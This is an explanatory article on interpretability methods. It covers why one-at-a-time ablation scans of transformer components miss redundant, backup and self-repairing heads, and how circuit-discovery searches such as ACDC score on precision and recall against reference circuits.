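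A scan tests each backup head while the name movers are still working, so it could easily miss all eight backup heads. If it flagged the circuit's other 18 heads, its recall would be 69%. Someone who wanted to remove the model's ability to do IOI would need to know about the missing eight, but an explanation of how the intact model chooses "Mary" might reasonably leave them out. That explanation would certainly need the name movers, which a scan could also underrate. The experiment doesn't show how much ablating each name mover alone would reduce performance, but if ablating all three reduces it by 5%, ablating one probably has little effect.

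A scan that ranks heads by damage would miss the negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, for a different reason. Patching them raised the logit difference, so they would rank near the bottom even though they strongly affect the answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which reduces the penalty when it is wrong. Ranking by the absolute size of the change would bring such heads to the top.

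Even the list of 26 heads may be incomplete. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the logit differences. The logit differences stayed close when they removed random groups of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the groups that produced the largest gap, they found some that left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. The full model must have contained something outside the circuit that could compensate for the missing heads.

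### One cause too many

A toy network with two components, a and b, shows why a scan can miss both. Suppose each outputs 1, and ablation replaces that output with 0.

| Network's output | Intact | Without a | Without b | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b), the larger of the two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a × b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a network's output is the maximum of two equal components, ablating either one changes nothing, so a scan misses both, even though the output depends entirely on them. If the output were their product instead, ablating either one would reduce it to zero, and a scan would find both. A better replacement value, such as the constant that optimal ablation fits, can't help with the maximum, because ablating either component alone already does no damage.

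The two components don't have to be equal for this to happen. If a is 3 and b is 2, ablating a lowers the maximum from 3 to 2, and ablating b doesn't change it. The scan scores a at 1 and b at 0, while ablating both lowers the maximum by 3.

The case of the maximum is an example of what philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose two people drop lit matches in a barn at the same moment, and either match alone would have burned it down. Neither match passes the but-for test, because the barn would have burned down without it.

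The backup name movers may be closer to what philosophers call preemption. Suppose one person burns down a barn with a match while a second person waits outside, ready to light another if the first goes out. The first match causes the fire but fails the but-for test, because the barn would have burned without it. Similarly, a scan that misses both the name movers and their backups may be right to leave out the backups, which are inactive, but wrong to leave out the name movers, which contribute to the output.

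In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for all three patterns in GPT-2 small, which they call OR (maximum), AND (product) and ADDER (sum) gates. On IOI, they ran one search that removed information from the original run and another that restored it to a corrupted run. They classed connections found only by the first search as AND, only by the second as OR, and by both as ADDER.

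They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. These results match the toy network, but the classification depends on both searches keeping a similar number of connections. If one search keeps many more, the classification can mislabel some ADDER connections as AND or OR.

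Searches that prune connections cumulatively can find part of an OR gate. Once the search has permanently removed one of two redundant connections, the other becomes necessary. An ablation scan restores each component before testing the next, so it never tests one redundant component with the other removed.

### Four heads that retrieve a code

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, compared the effects of individual and joint ablation in a model with 128 heads. Xu trained the model on short stories and on prompts that introduced a secret code and later required the model to repeat it. Four heads in the first layer attended strongly to the place where the code first appeared. Xu had identified these heads by tracking how varied each head's output became across prompts as the model learned the task, which required no ablation.

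| Heads zeroed | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | – |
| L0H3 | 83.1% | 1.2 points |
| L0H6 | 80.7% | 3.6 points |
| L0H14 | 77.2% | 7.1 points |
| L0H15 | 59.6% | 24.7 points |
| All four | 15.1% | 69.2 points |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 84.7% | None |

The individual drops add up to 36.6 points, little more than half the joint drop. A scan with a 10-point threshold would flag only L0H15, a recall of 25% if the four heads are the reference set. A 5-point threshold would add L0H14. L0H3 would be very hard to find, because zeroing a random set of heads in the first layer also lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

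(These figures come from a checkpoint partway through training. A caption in the paper gives about 96% for the intact model and 20% without the four heads at the same checkpoint, but the gap is similar.)

The results don't prove that the heads compensate for one another, because accuracy can hide separate contributions. Suppose the correct code leads the next most likely one by 3 logits, and each of the four heads adds 1 logit to that lead. Removing any one head still leaves a lead of 2, so accuracy doesn't change, but removing all four puts the correct code 1 logit behind, and the model gets the answer wrong. The heads' contributions just add up in this example, and a scan that measured the logit difference would find all four heads.

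These four heads may not be a complete reference set, because a search without ablation can also miss contributors. Xu trained the model again from a different random starting point and picked four heads in its last two layers. Zeroing them lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%. But zeroing the four first-layer heads from the earlier model lowered it to 25.1%, even though Xu's method hadn't picked them in the new one.

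A strict threshold makes individual effects even easier to miss. In the translation model that Michel and colleagues scanned, a search for heads whose removal significantly hurt performance would have flagged only four of the 96. The study drew attention to how many heads a trained model can do without, but it did not show that the 88 heads without a significant effect could all be removed together without harm.

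A significance test shows only whether a change stands out from the variation between test sentences. Suppose each of the 88 heads improved the translation score by 0.05 points, and the test could detect only changes of at least 0.2. It would flag none of them, yet removing them all would lower the score by 4.4 points if their effects added up. With more test sentences, the same scan would flag more heads.

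### Whether the network repairs itself

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from training with dropout, which encourages redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla language model that was trained without dropout. Dropout may still contribute in GPT-2 small, but a network can compensate for ablated components without it.

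Researchers gave a model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole attention layers by replacing their outputs with outputs from other prompts. For each layer, they measured two effects on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers respond. If later layers relied on the missing output, the total effect should have been at least as large as the direct effect. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, which suggests that later layers made up for part of the loss.

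In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. Late MLP blocks, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

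McGrath and colleagues use a toy equation to show two different reasons an ablation can have no effect. One component outputs x and a later one adds f, so the result is x + f. If f is always −x, the result is 0 with or without the first component. That component never affects the result, so its low score is correct. If f is instead 0 when x has its normal value, and equals that value when x is missing, ablating the first component still doesn't change the result. But in the intact network the result comes entirely from that component, so its low score is misleading.

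Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to individual heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the correct token's logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. In Pythia-1B and several other models, later components partly made up for the loss of many late-layer heads. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss, leaving the correct token with a higher logit than before the ablation.

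Part of the repair came from normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so normalization scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If ablating the head raises the scale by 2%, the new logit is 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79. The head's score is only 0.21, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

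Another part of the self-repair came from neurons that normally oppose the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Different neurons did this on different tokens. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

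Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. In their account, nothing switches on to repair the network. Some later units oppose the ablated component all the time, and an ablation releases that opposition. They tested this by varying a component's signal gradually instead of deleting it, while four language models judged statements true or false. At a dose of 1 the component had its normal output, at 0 it was neutral between true and false, and at −1 it had its output on the opposite statement. They predicted that a later unit's contribution to the correct answer would follow a straight line:

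contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the ablated component, and γ is the strength of the connection. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the unit contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 at a dose of 0, so after a deletion it would look like a backup that had just taken over. But at a dose of 0.5 the unit would already be halfway between those values, at −0.5, whereas a backup that switched on only after a large loss would still be at −2.

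Ahmad and colleagues could measure the predicted connection for 68 of the 81 units they tested. Of these, 52 opposed the component's signal and 16 reinforced it. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5, with a median error within 9% of each unit's range. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

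This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least in the units they tested, but weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way. They chose the 81 units because the units' weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth, and studied them only on true-or-false judgements. Three of the ten IOI heads didn't follow the rule.

The papers also disagree less than they appear to. The neurons that Rushing and Nanda found, which oppose a head and do so less when it is removed, already fit the newer account. Rushing and Nanda also warned that self-repair may be a by-product of pushing the model into unfamiliar states. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalization, compared with the earlier estimate of around 30%. But the earlier figure is a share of a head's direct effect after a deletion, whereas theirs is a share of the change in other units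 after a swap towards the opposite answer, which needn't shrink the residual stream as a deletion does.

Whether a scan misses a component depends on how much of the component's effect is repaired and how important the component was. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest. A head with a direct effect of 1 would still score 0.3 after a 70% repair, well above a head with an effect of 0.01. Heads near the threshold are easier to miss, because a small difference in repair can determine whether the scan flags them. The problem may not affect induction heads and previous-token heads, which didn't seem to undergo much self-repair, though the evidence for that is anecdotal.

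### Why patching can find what ablation misses

Redundancy can make ablation and patching disagree even if no component responds when another is removed. Khemais (2026) proved this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for an idealised network that sums its components' contributions and answers A if the total is positive or B if it is negative.

Suppose the total starts at 0.5 and the network has three components. Each component contributes 1 on the first input and −0.5 on the second. The total is then 3.5 on the first input, for which the network answers A, and −1 on the second, for which it answers B. The following results come from changing the network while it runs on the second input.

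| Change | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | B |
| Patch one component from the first input | 0.5 | A |
| Ablate one component | −0.5 | B |
| Ablate all three | 0.5 | A |

Patching any one component changes the answer, even though ablating it doesn't. Patching moves the total by 1.5, the difference between the component's contributions on the two inputs. Ablation removes only its contribution on the current input, which is 0.5. By the theorem, neither quantity bounds the other.

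The same theorem covers supporting components. If a component contributes −2 on both inputs, patching it has no effect, but ablating it moves the total by 2 and may well change the answer.

Each ablation in the three-component network removes half of the network's margin without changing its answer, so a scan that counted only changed answers would flag nothing. Recording the total would show the reduction.

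In real networks, though, an MLP block takes the attention heads' output as input, so ablating a head also changes the block's output. Khemais tested the theory on small transformers and found that it predicted an ablation's effects less accurately when these interactions were stronger. The rank correlation between interaction strength and prediction accuracy was −0.83 over 39 ablations.

### Ablating components together

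Joint ablation can reveal that several components share a function, but an experimenter first has to decide which components to ablate together. Wang and colleagues worked in stages, ablating the heads they had found and then searching again. The Shapley value is a more systematic approach. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s to divide the result of a game among its players. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) describes a version in which the players are a network's units and the result is the network's performance. It also extends the method to outputs with many parts, such as a generated picture of a face.

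A component's Shapley value is the average amount the output improves when the component is added to subsets of the others. The average covers every possible order of restoring the components one by one, starting with all of them ablated, and counts each order equally.

When a and b both equal 1, whichever component comes first raises max(a, b) from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each adds 0.5 on average. For the product, the first component adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each again averages 0.5.

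| Output | Score of each component in a scan | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0.5 |
| a × b | 1 | 0.5 |
| a + b | 1 | 1 |

The two components' Shapley values add up to the damage from ablating both, which is 1 for the maximum and the product and 2 for the sum. A scan's scores add up to 0 for the maximum and 2 for the product. Shapley values find both members of a redundant pair. They can't distinguish that pair from two components that are both necessary, but comparing them with the scan's scores can.

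The number of combinations to test doubles with each extra component, because every component can be present or absent. Two components have four combinations, and Xu's four heads have 16, of which the paper reports six. GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls the exact calculation of Shapley values for an image's pixels almost impossible for large images and networks.

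Researchers can estimate the values from a random sample of orders instead. For 144 heads, 1,000 orders would take roughly 144,000 evaluations, compared with 145 for a scan. Some searches ablate random groups of heads to reduce the number of evaluations further.

Fakhar and Hilgetag could use this kind of averaging because their Space Invaders network was small. Neuron 0 would have ranked low in an ordinary scan, but the averaging ranked it first. Other neurons had probably made up for its loss when it was the only one missing.

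Neuron 0 could top that ranking without having contributed most in the intact network, because the average includes many heavily damaged networks, where a normally idle component can matter. Suppose one head supplies an answer and a backup supplies it only when the first head is gone. Either head alone is enough, as with max(a, b), so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. To find out which head normally supplies the answer, an experimenter would have to measure their direct effects in the intact network, as Wang and colleagues did with path patching.

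## Precision and recall where the right components are known

Researchers can get a reference set either by building a network that runs a program they chose in advance, or by using a circuit that someone has worked out by hand in an ordinary network. The best-known comparisons score searches more elaborate than an ablation scan, and these searches mostly flag too few components. Their lists are largely correct but leave out much of the reference set.

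### Networks built to run a known program

Tracr compiles a program into a transformer by setting the network's weights directly, without training. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLP blocks can do. One such program, x-proportion, reads a list of letters and gives the share of x's so far at each position. For the list a, x, b, x, it gives 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program shows which of the transformer's components compute these shares.

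Tracr's networks don't look much like trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to follow known programs. They started with a compiled network and matched each of its working components to a component of a new transformer. They ran both networks on one input, replaced a matched component's output in each with its output on a second input, and trained the new network until the two gave the same answers.

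That wasn't enough, because the unmatched components could still help to produce the answer. So Gupta and colleagues also swapped the outputs of those components and penalised any change in the answer. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs, such as reversing a list or looking for spam keywords, and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

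### Three searches scored against published circuits

Conmy and colleagues compared three ways of finding a circuit. The first was Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), the procedure that kept 68 connections for the year-completion task.

1. Start at the network's output, with every connection intact.
2. Pick one connection into the current component and replace what it carries with its value on a contrasting prompt.
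3. Measure how much further the predictions move from those of the intact model.
4. If the increase is below a threshold, leave the connection ablated for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Test the component's other incoming connections, then move back through the network and repeat.

Unlike a scan, ACDC never restores the connections it removes, so the order of testing can affect the result and small losses can build up. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and removing any one of 50 connections adds 0.005 to the loss. ACDC removes all 50, which raises the loss by 0.25 if the effects add up. A scan with the same threshold wouldn't flag any of the 50 either, but it would never remove them all at once.

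The second method, subnetwork probing, gives each component a dial that blends its normal output with its output on the contrasting prompt. Gradient descent adjusts all the dials together, with a penalty for leaving components on. The method then rounds each dial to fully on or fully off.

The third, head importance scoring, is the closest to an ablation scan. Conmy and colleagues adapted it from Michel and colleagues and extended it to MLP blocks. It scores every component in the intact network and keeps those with the highest scores, but it estimates the effect of replacing a component instead of measuring it:

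score = average of |(normal output − contrasting output) · slope|

The slope is how sensitive the metric is to small changes in the component's output, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results.

Conmy and colleagues varied each method's threshold and plotted its true-positive rate (recall) against its false-positive rate. The area under this curve is roughly the chance that the method ranks a random member of the reference set above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the areas for three tasks with hand-made reference circuits. In the docstring task, a small model fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

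| Task | What the curve scores | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Connections | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Components | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.668 |
| Later year | Connections | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Later year | Components | 0.890 | 0.827 | 0.642 |
| Docstring | Connections | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | Components | 0.950 | 0.928 | 0.881 |

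ACDC did best throughout, but only in this setup. When Conmy and colleagues replaced the contrasting values with zeros, ACDC's area under the curve for IOI connections fell to 0.539, barely better than guessing, while head importance scoring stayed at 0.792.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on 16 InterpBench networks, this time without head importance scoring. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing: a randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Edge attribution patching, which relies on the gradient at a single point, did much worse. EAP-IG, the version that averages several gradients, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in these networks, which may explain why methods that depend on gradients struggled.

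### A good curve with mostly wrong hits

None of these areas gives the precision, because the area under the curve doesn't depend on how rare the correct connections are. Conmy and colleagues' reference set for IOI has 1,041 of GPT-2 small's 32,923 connections, or 3.2%. Suppose a search finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The area under straight lines from that point to the corners of the plot is 0.85, about as good as ACDC's. But the search has flagged 833 connections correctly and 3,188 wrongly, so its precision is only 21%.

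For an actual pair of rates, there is *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. The study pruned GPT-2 small's heads one after another, from the last layer to the first, replacing each with its average output. It kept a head only if removing it changed the predictions by more than a threshold. For IOI, it kept 57.4% of the 26 heads in the reference circuit and 5.95% of the other 118, or about 15 and 7 heads. The base-rate formula then gives

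precision = 0.574 × 0.181 / (0.574 × 0.181 + 0.0595 × 0.819) = 0.68

so about two thirds of the hits were right. If a search for connections had the same two rates, it would flag about 600 correctly and 1,900 wrongly, and its precision would be 24%.

The study ran three tasks, each with and without also pruning the MLP blocks. The precision figures below come from applying the same formula to the study's average rates for heads.

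| Task | MLP blocks pruned too | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | No | 57.4% | 5.95% | 68% |
| IOI | Yes | 35.7% | 0.99% | 89% |
| Three-letter acronyms | No | 20.0% | 0.30% | 80% |
| Three-letter acronyms | Yes | 40.0% | 0.59% | 80% |
| Later year | No | 37.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Later year | Yes | 25.0% | 0% | 100% |

ACDC gave a similar result at strict thresholds. One run on IOI kept nine heads, all of them in the reference circuit, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 35%. On the later-year task, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of them among the 262 in the reference set, for a recall of 26%. At a looser threshold on IOI, it also found the negative name movers, along with many heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't listed.

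Low recall is to be expected when a search prunes cumulatively, because it stops at a set of components sufficient for the task. In the acronym task, the pruned model kept an average of about two heads and all its MLP blocks, and still got 99.9% of answers right. The missing heads therefore weren't needed once average outputs replaced them. The study suggests that some of these heads contribute very little, and that an average output is an adequate substitute for others.

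When the study replaced component outputs with zeros instead of averages, it could remove only about 20% of the model's parameters on the acronym task before accuracy collapsed, compared with 33% for the two-head model. Some of the extra components it had to keep are probably supporting components that matter mostly through their average output, so a hand-made circuit based on mean ablation could easily leave them out.

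### Ablating one component at a time

Gupta and colleagues also ran something very close to an ablation scan to check their networks, ablating each component separately and recording how often the answer was wrong. They gave the range of these error rates for components inside and outside each circuit, but didn't calculate precision or recall. If the lowest rate inside a circuit is above the highest rate outside it, some threshold would flag exactly the right components.

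| Replacement | Networks where a threshold could separate the two groups |
|---|---|
| Output on another input | 15 of 16 |
| Average output | 15 of 16 |
| Zero | 12 of 16 |

With the right threshold, then, a scan of most of these networks would have perfect precision and perfect recall.

Zero ablation failed badly on some of the others. One program computes the share of opening tokens minus the share of closing tokens. Zeroing a component in its circuit spoiled between 82% and 98% of the answers, but zeroing one outside it spoiled a median of 75% and as many as 100%. A threshold low enough to find the whole circuit would also have flagged at least a quarter of the other components. In the network that detects spam keywords, zeroing any component in the circuit had no effect, while zeroing one outside it spoiled up to 10% of the answers.

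The training explains why zero ablation gives different results. Training penalised outside components if replacing their outputs with those from another input changed the answer, but these components could still supply a constant that the rest of the network relied on, like the component that always outputs 5. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the outside components with high zero-ablation scores had small outputs that hardly varied.

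The near-perfect results are much weaker evidence about ordinary networks. The training specifically discouraged the kind of false hit that swapping outputs would reveal. Each network also performs only one task, so it has no general-purpose parts. Finally, the reference set includes every component the program uses, so supporting components count as correct hits.

Even these reference circuits are incomplete. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the outside components with averages at once, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On x-proportion it fell to zero, although most answers were off by less than 0.25. They had tested the outside components one at a time during training, so those components could still matter as a group. For later networks, they swapped random groups of outside components during training to discourage backup components.

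They then applied the same one-at-a-time test to GPT-2 small, using outputs from other prompts and 10,000 IOI examples. Each score is the share of prompts that the model answers incorrectly after the ablation.

| Components | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the IOI circuit | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Outside it | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

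Components in the circuit scored three times as high as the others on average, but the two groups' scores overlap. To find three quarters of the circuit, a scan would need a threshold of about 0.008, which is also a typical score for components outside it. Suppose the components outside the circuit are the other 118 heads and 11 MLP blocks. Precision would be 38% if the threshold flagged a quarter of them and 23% if it flagged half. Flagging every component would give 17%. These estimates are rough because the published scores have only three decimal places.

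The scores also include prompts that the intact model gets wrong, so an ablation that scores 0.008 may have done almost nothing. A researcher would probably choose a higher threshold and accept lower recall. At a threshold of 0.014, a scan would find half of the circuit and flag less than a quarter of the outside group.

These figures leave out the first MLP block, which isn't in the published circuit. Ablating it spoiled 99.9% of the answers, so it would be a false positive at the top of the list.

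### When the right answer depends on the ablation

Even in a compiled network, the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that one connection in the compiled network x-proportion belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

The connection runs from the input to the attention head in the second layer, and the head uses only the position of each letter from it. Resample ablation replaces the connection's value with its value on another list. The positions are the same in every list, so the head still receives the right ones. Zero ablation erases the positions, and the program fails.

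Conmy and colleagues had included this connection in their reference set. On x-proportion, ACDC scored a perfect area of 1 with zeros but only 0.679 with values from other inputs. Miller and colleagues removed the connection from the reference set and ran ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring with values from other inputs. All three recovered the circuit perfectly, so the apparent weakness of the methods was at least partly a mismatch between the search and the reference.

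The same choice arises in language models. For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the components that register that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it should include only those that choose between the names. The right circuit therefore depends on what researchers want to explain.

Another difference is that Miller and colleagues scored each connection separately in their version of subnetwork probing and head importance scoring. The original methods scored whole components, and Conmy and colleagues then counted every connection between two important components as a hit. This rule can create false hits from a correct list of components, because two components can both matter even if nothing important passes directly between them.

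Miller and colleagues also compared the two kinds of ablation on the IOI circuit. Ablating a component changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating a connection changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections, but they tested it by ablating the heads outside it, and found that it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated all the connections outside the circuit, at the token positions that Wang and colleagues specified, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

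Replacing averages with outputs from individual prompts lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position. Results like these might have led Wang and colleagues to include different connections, which would have changed the reference set for every later IOI precision figure.

### Hits that the reference set lacks

The main objection to all the figures for hand-made circuits is that some of the "false" hits may be real contributors. In the docstring task, for example, researchers had found eight heads by hand. At one threshold, ACDC found five of these and one other, L1H0, for a precision of 83% and a recall of 63%. But the researchers later added L1H0 to their circuit because it improved performance, and two of the heads that ACDC missed turned out to be irrelevant to these prompts. With those corrections, the same six hits have a precision of 100% and a recall of 86%.

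The remaining miss, L1H2, was a head that the researchers themselves considered helpful but not essential. ACDC found it when the threshold was lower.

A correction of this size would change the IOI result too. If the seven extra heads in the pruning study do contribute to IOI, the study's precision rises from 68% to 100%, but its recall rises only from 57% to about 66%, because the reference set also grows, to 33 heads. Zhang and colleagues could reproduce many more of the model's errors after restoring heads outside the published circuit, which is some reason to think the circuit omits heads that contribute.

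Reference sets can also contain too much. Wang and colleagues described connections between groups of heads, which Conmy and colleagues converted to individual connections by linking every head in one group to every head in the next. Some of the resulting 1,041 connections may carry nothing useful, and a search that correctly leaves those out would still lose recall. For the later-year task, Conmy and colleagues left out many early connections that would have made up more than half of the circuit. They acknowledge that these choices limit what their comparison can show.

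They also ran a test that needs no reference set. They scrambled a network's weights so that it could no longer do its task, then searched it for a circuit that reproduced the original network's behaviour. No such circuit existed, so any success would suggest that the method finds circuits that aren't there. Subnetwork probing and head importance scoring made some progress when activations were replaced with zeros, and subnetwork probing made a little when the replacements came from contrasting inputs. ACDC seemed less prone to this. The test doesn't measure what share of hits in a normal network is false, but its result can't be due to an incomplete reference set.

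The evidence doesn't support "low precision, high recall" as a general rule. The pruning study found high precision and low recall on all three of its tasks, and in networks built around a known program, ablating one component at a time could nearly always separate the right components from the rest. Low precision with high recall seems to appear in GPT-2 small when the threshold is low enough to find most of the IOI circuit, but that estimate is rough and depends on a reference set that is probably incomplete.

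## Following a scan with tests that remove false hits

A scan with a low threshold flags many wrong components along with the right ones, so it is more useful as a first filter than as a final answer. A researcher can scan every component quickly, then run slower tests on only the shortlist. Several studies from 2026 did this, with mixed results.

### How much a second test can help

The invented scan from the first section flagged 60 of 144 heads: 18 of the 20 in the reference set and 42 false hits. Suppose a second test keeps 90% of the true hits and 10% of the false ones, and a third test does the same to the heads that remain.

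| Stage | True hits | False hits | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 18 | 42 | 30% | 90% |
| Second test | About 16 | About 4 | 79% | 81% |
| Third test | About 15 | Fewer than 1 | 97% | 73% |

Each test multiplies the ratio of true hits to false hits by nine, because it keeps a nine times larger share of the true hits than of the false ones. A shortlist with a precision of only 3% would rise to about 22% after one such test, so a search for very rare components may need several. Recall can only fall, because the later tests don't cover the two heads that the scan missed. This is a good reason to start with a low threshold.

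The arithmetic assumes that the tests' errors are independent. Suppose the second test, applied to all 144 heads, would pass 18 of the 20 in the reference set and 12 of the other 124. The scan flagged about a third of those 124. If the two tests' errors are independent, about a third of the 12 will be on the shortlist, which gives the four false hits in the table. But if both tests are wrong about the same heads, all 12 will be on the shortlist, and precision will be only 60% even if all 18 true hits are on it too.

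A second ablation test is likely to produce the same false hits as the first. Ablating a supporting component can hurt performance on new prompts as well as old ones, and under mean ablation as well as zero ablation. Activation patching is a better second test because it replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another, which changes only what differs between the two prompts.

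### Six heads in a jet tagger

Rai and Ganguly (2026) followed a scan with several further tests in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied a small transformer that distinguishes jets that began with a top quark from those that began with lighter quarks or gluons. Jets are the narrow sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. The network has 16 attention heads in four layers, followed by two blocks that turn their output into a decision.

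Rai and Ganguly zeroed each of the 16 heads and measured the drop in the logit difference between the two classes, averaged over five separately trained copies of the network. They counted 12 heads as having a statistically significant effect, but kept only the top six rather than all 12.

| Step | What it tested | Heads left |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Damage from removing each head | 6 of 16 |
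| Path patching | How the six heads affect one another | 6 |
| Restoring heads one at a time | Whether the six are enough | 6 |
| 200 random sets of six | Whether other sets do as well | 6 |

The later steps removed none of the six, so their value depends on what they confirmed.

Path patching normally changes a component's output only along chosen routes, as Wang and colleagues did when they looked for the name movers. Rai and Ganguly used a broader version that included effects along any route. They replaced a jet's particles with another jet's, ran the network, restored one head's original output, and measured how much a later head's output changed. Restoring L0H1 changed the later heads' outputs most (1.19 to 1.45 on their scale), followed by L0H2 (0.85 to 0.90). They concluded that L0H1 is the main source of the signal and L0H2 a secondary one, that three heads in the next layer relay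 the signal, and that L3H3 reads it out.

These results show that the six heads influence one another, but Rai and Ganguly never patched the other ten, which might have scored as high. They also measured how much of the original logit difference each head restored, where 1 means all of it, and L0H1 scored 4.25. But swapping the particles had changed the average logit difference by only 0.068, and dividing by such a small number makes the score hard to interpret. A score of 4.25 is a shift of about 0.29, while the averages for the two classes are about 6 apart.

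A minimality test checks whether a circuit needs all its members, typically by removing each in turn to see whether the circuit gets worse. Rai and Ganguly acknowledge that they didn't run a true one. They switched off the heads outside the circuit and built the circuit up one head at a time, scoring each stage by the area under the curve (AUC), where guessing gives 0.5. L0H1 alone scored 0.868, all six heads scored 0.953, and the full network scored 0.979. Adding L1H3 raised the score by 0.038, but adding L0H2 raised it by less than 0.004. L0H2 might therefore be a false hit, or it might have raised the score more if it had been added before L0H1.

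The random sets, which serve as a matched control, averaged 0.869, and eight of the 200 did at least as well as the chosen six. If that share is typical, about 320 of the 8,008 possible sets would too, so the chosen set is unusually good but far from unique. Much of the information the task needs is also present before any of the 16 heads acts. A simple classifier that Rai and Ganguly trained on the network's representation of the particles at that point scored 0.918.

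They also removed the six heads in pairs. Removing two from the same layer did much less damage than the two separate removals added together, which they took as a sign of redundancy. But in all four of these pairs, removing both heads did the same damage, to within rounding, as removing just one of them. For example, the damage calculated from their figures is 1.51 for removing L0H1 and 0.73 for removing L0H2, and they report 0.73 for removing both. Perhaps the program restored the first head when it switched off the second. If so, the tests of six-head circuits, which switch off several heads per layer, need checking too.

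### From 1,152 heads to one

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) removed most of the shortlist with later tests. Their prompts contain a record with a website's name and IP address (its numerical address on the internet), followed by a question such as "What is the IP address of this website?", and the model has to copy the answer from the record. The researchers filtered the heads in four steps.

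1. Zero each head, measure the drop in the answer's log-probability, and keep the 50 heads with the largest drops.
2. Patch each of these heads in both directions between the original prompt and one with the same record that asks for the website's category.
3. Discard heads that fail a selectivity filter, then keep the 20 with the largest patching effects.
4. Train a probe on each head's output to detect retrieval, and discard heads whose probes often give false alarms when the question is only what "IP" stands for.

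| Model | Heads scanned | After step 1 | After step 3 | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 128 | 50 | 20 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 128 | 50 | 20 | 4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 224 | 50 | 20 | 2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 280 | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 50 | 20 | 1 |

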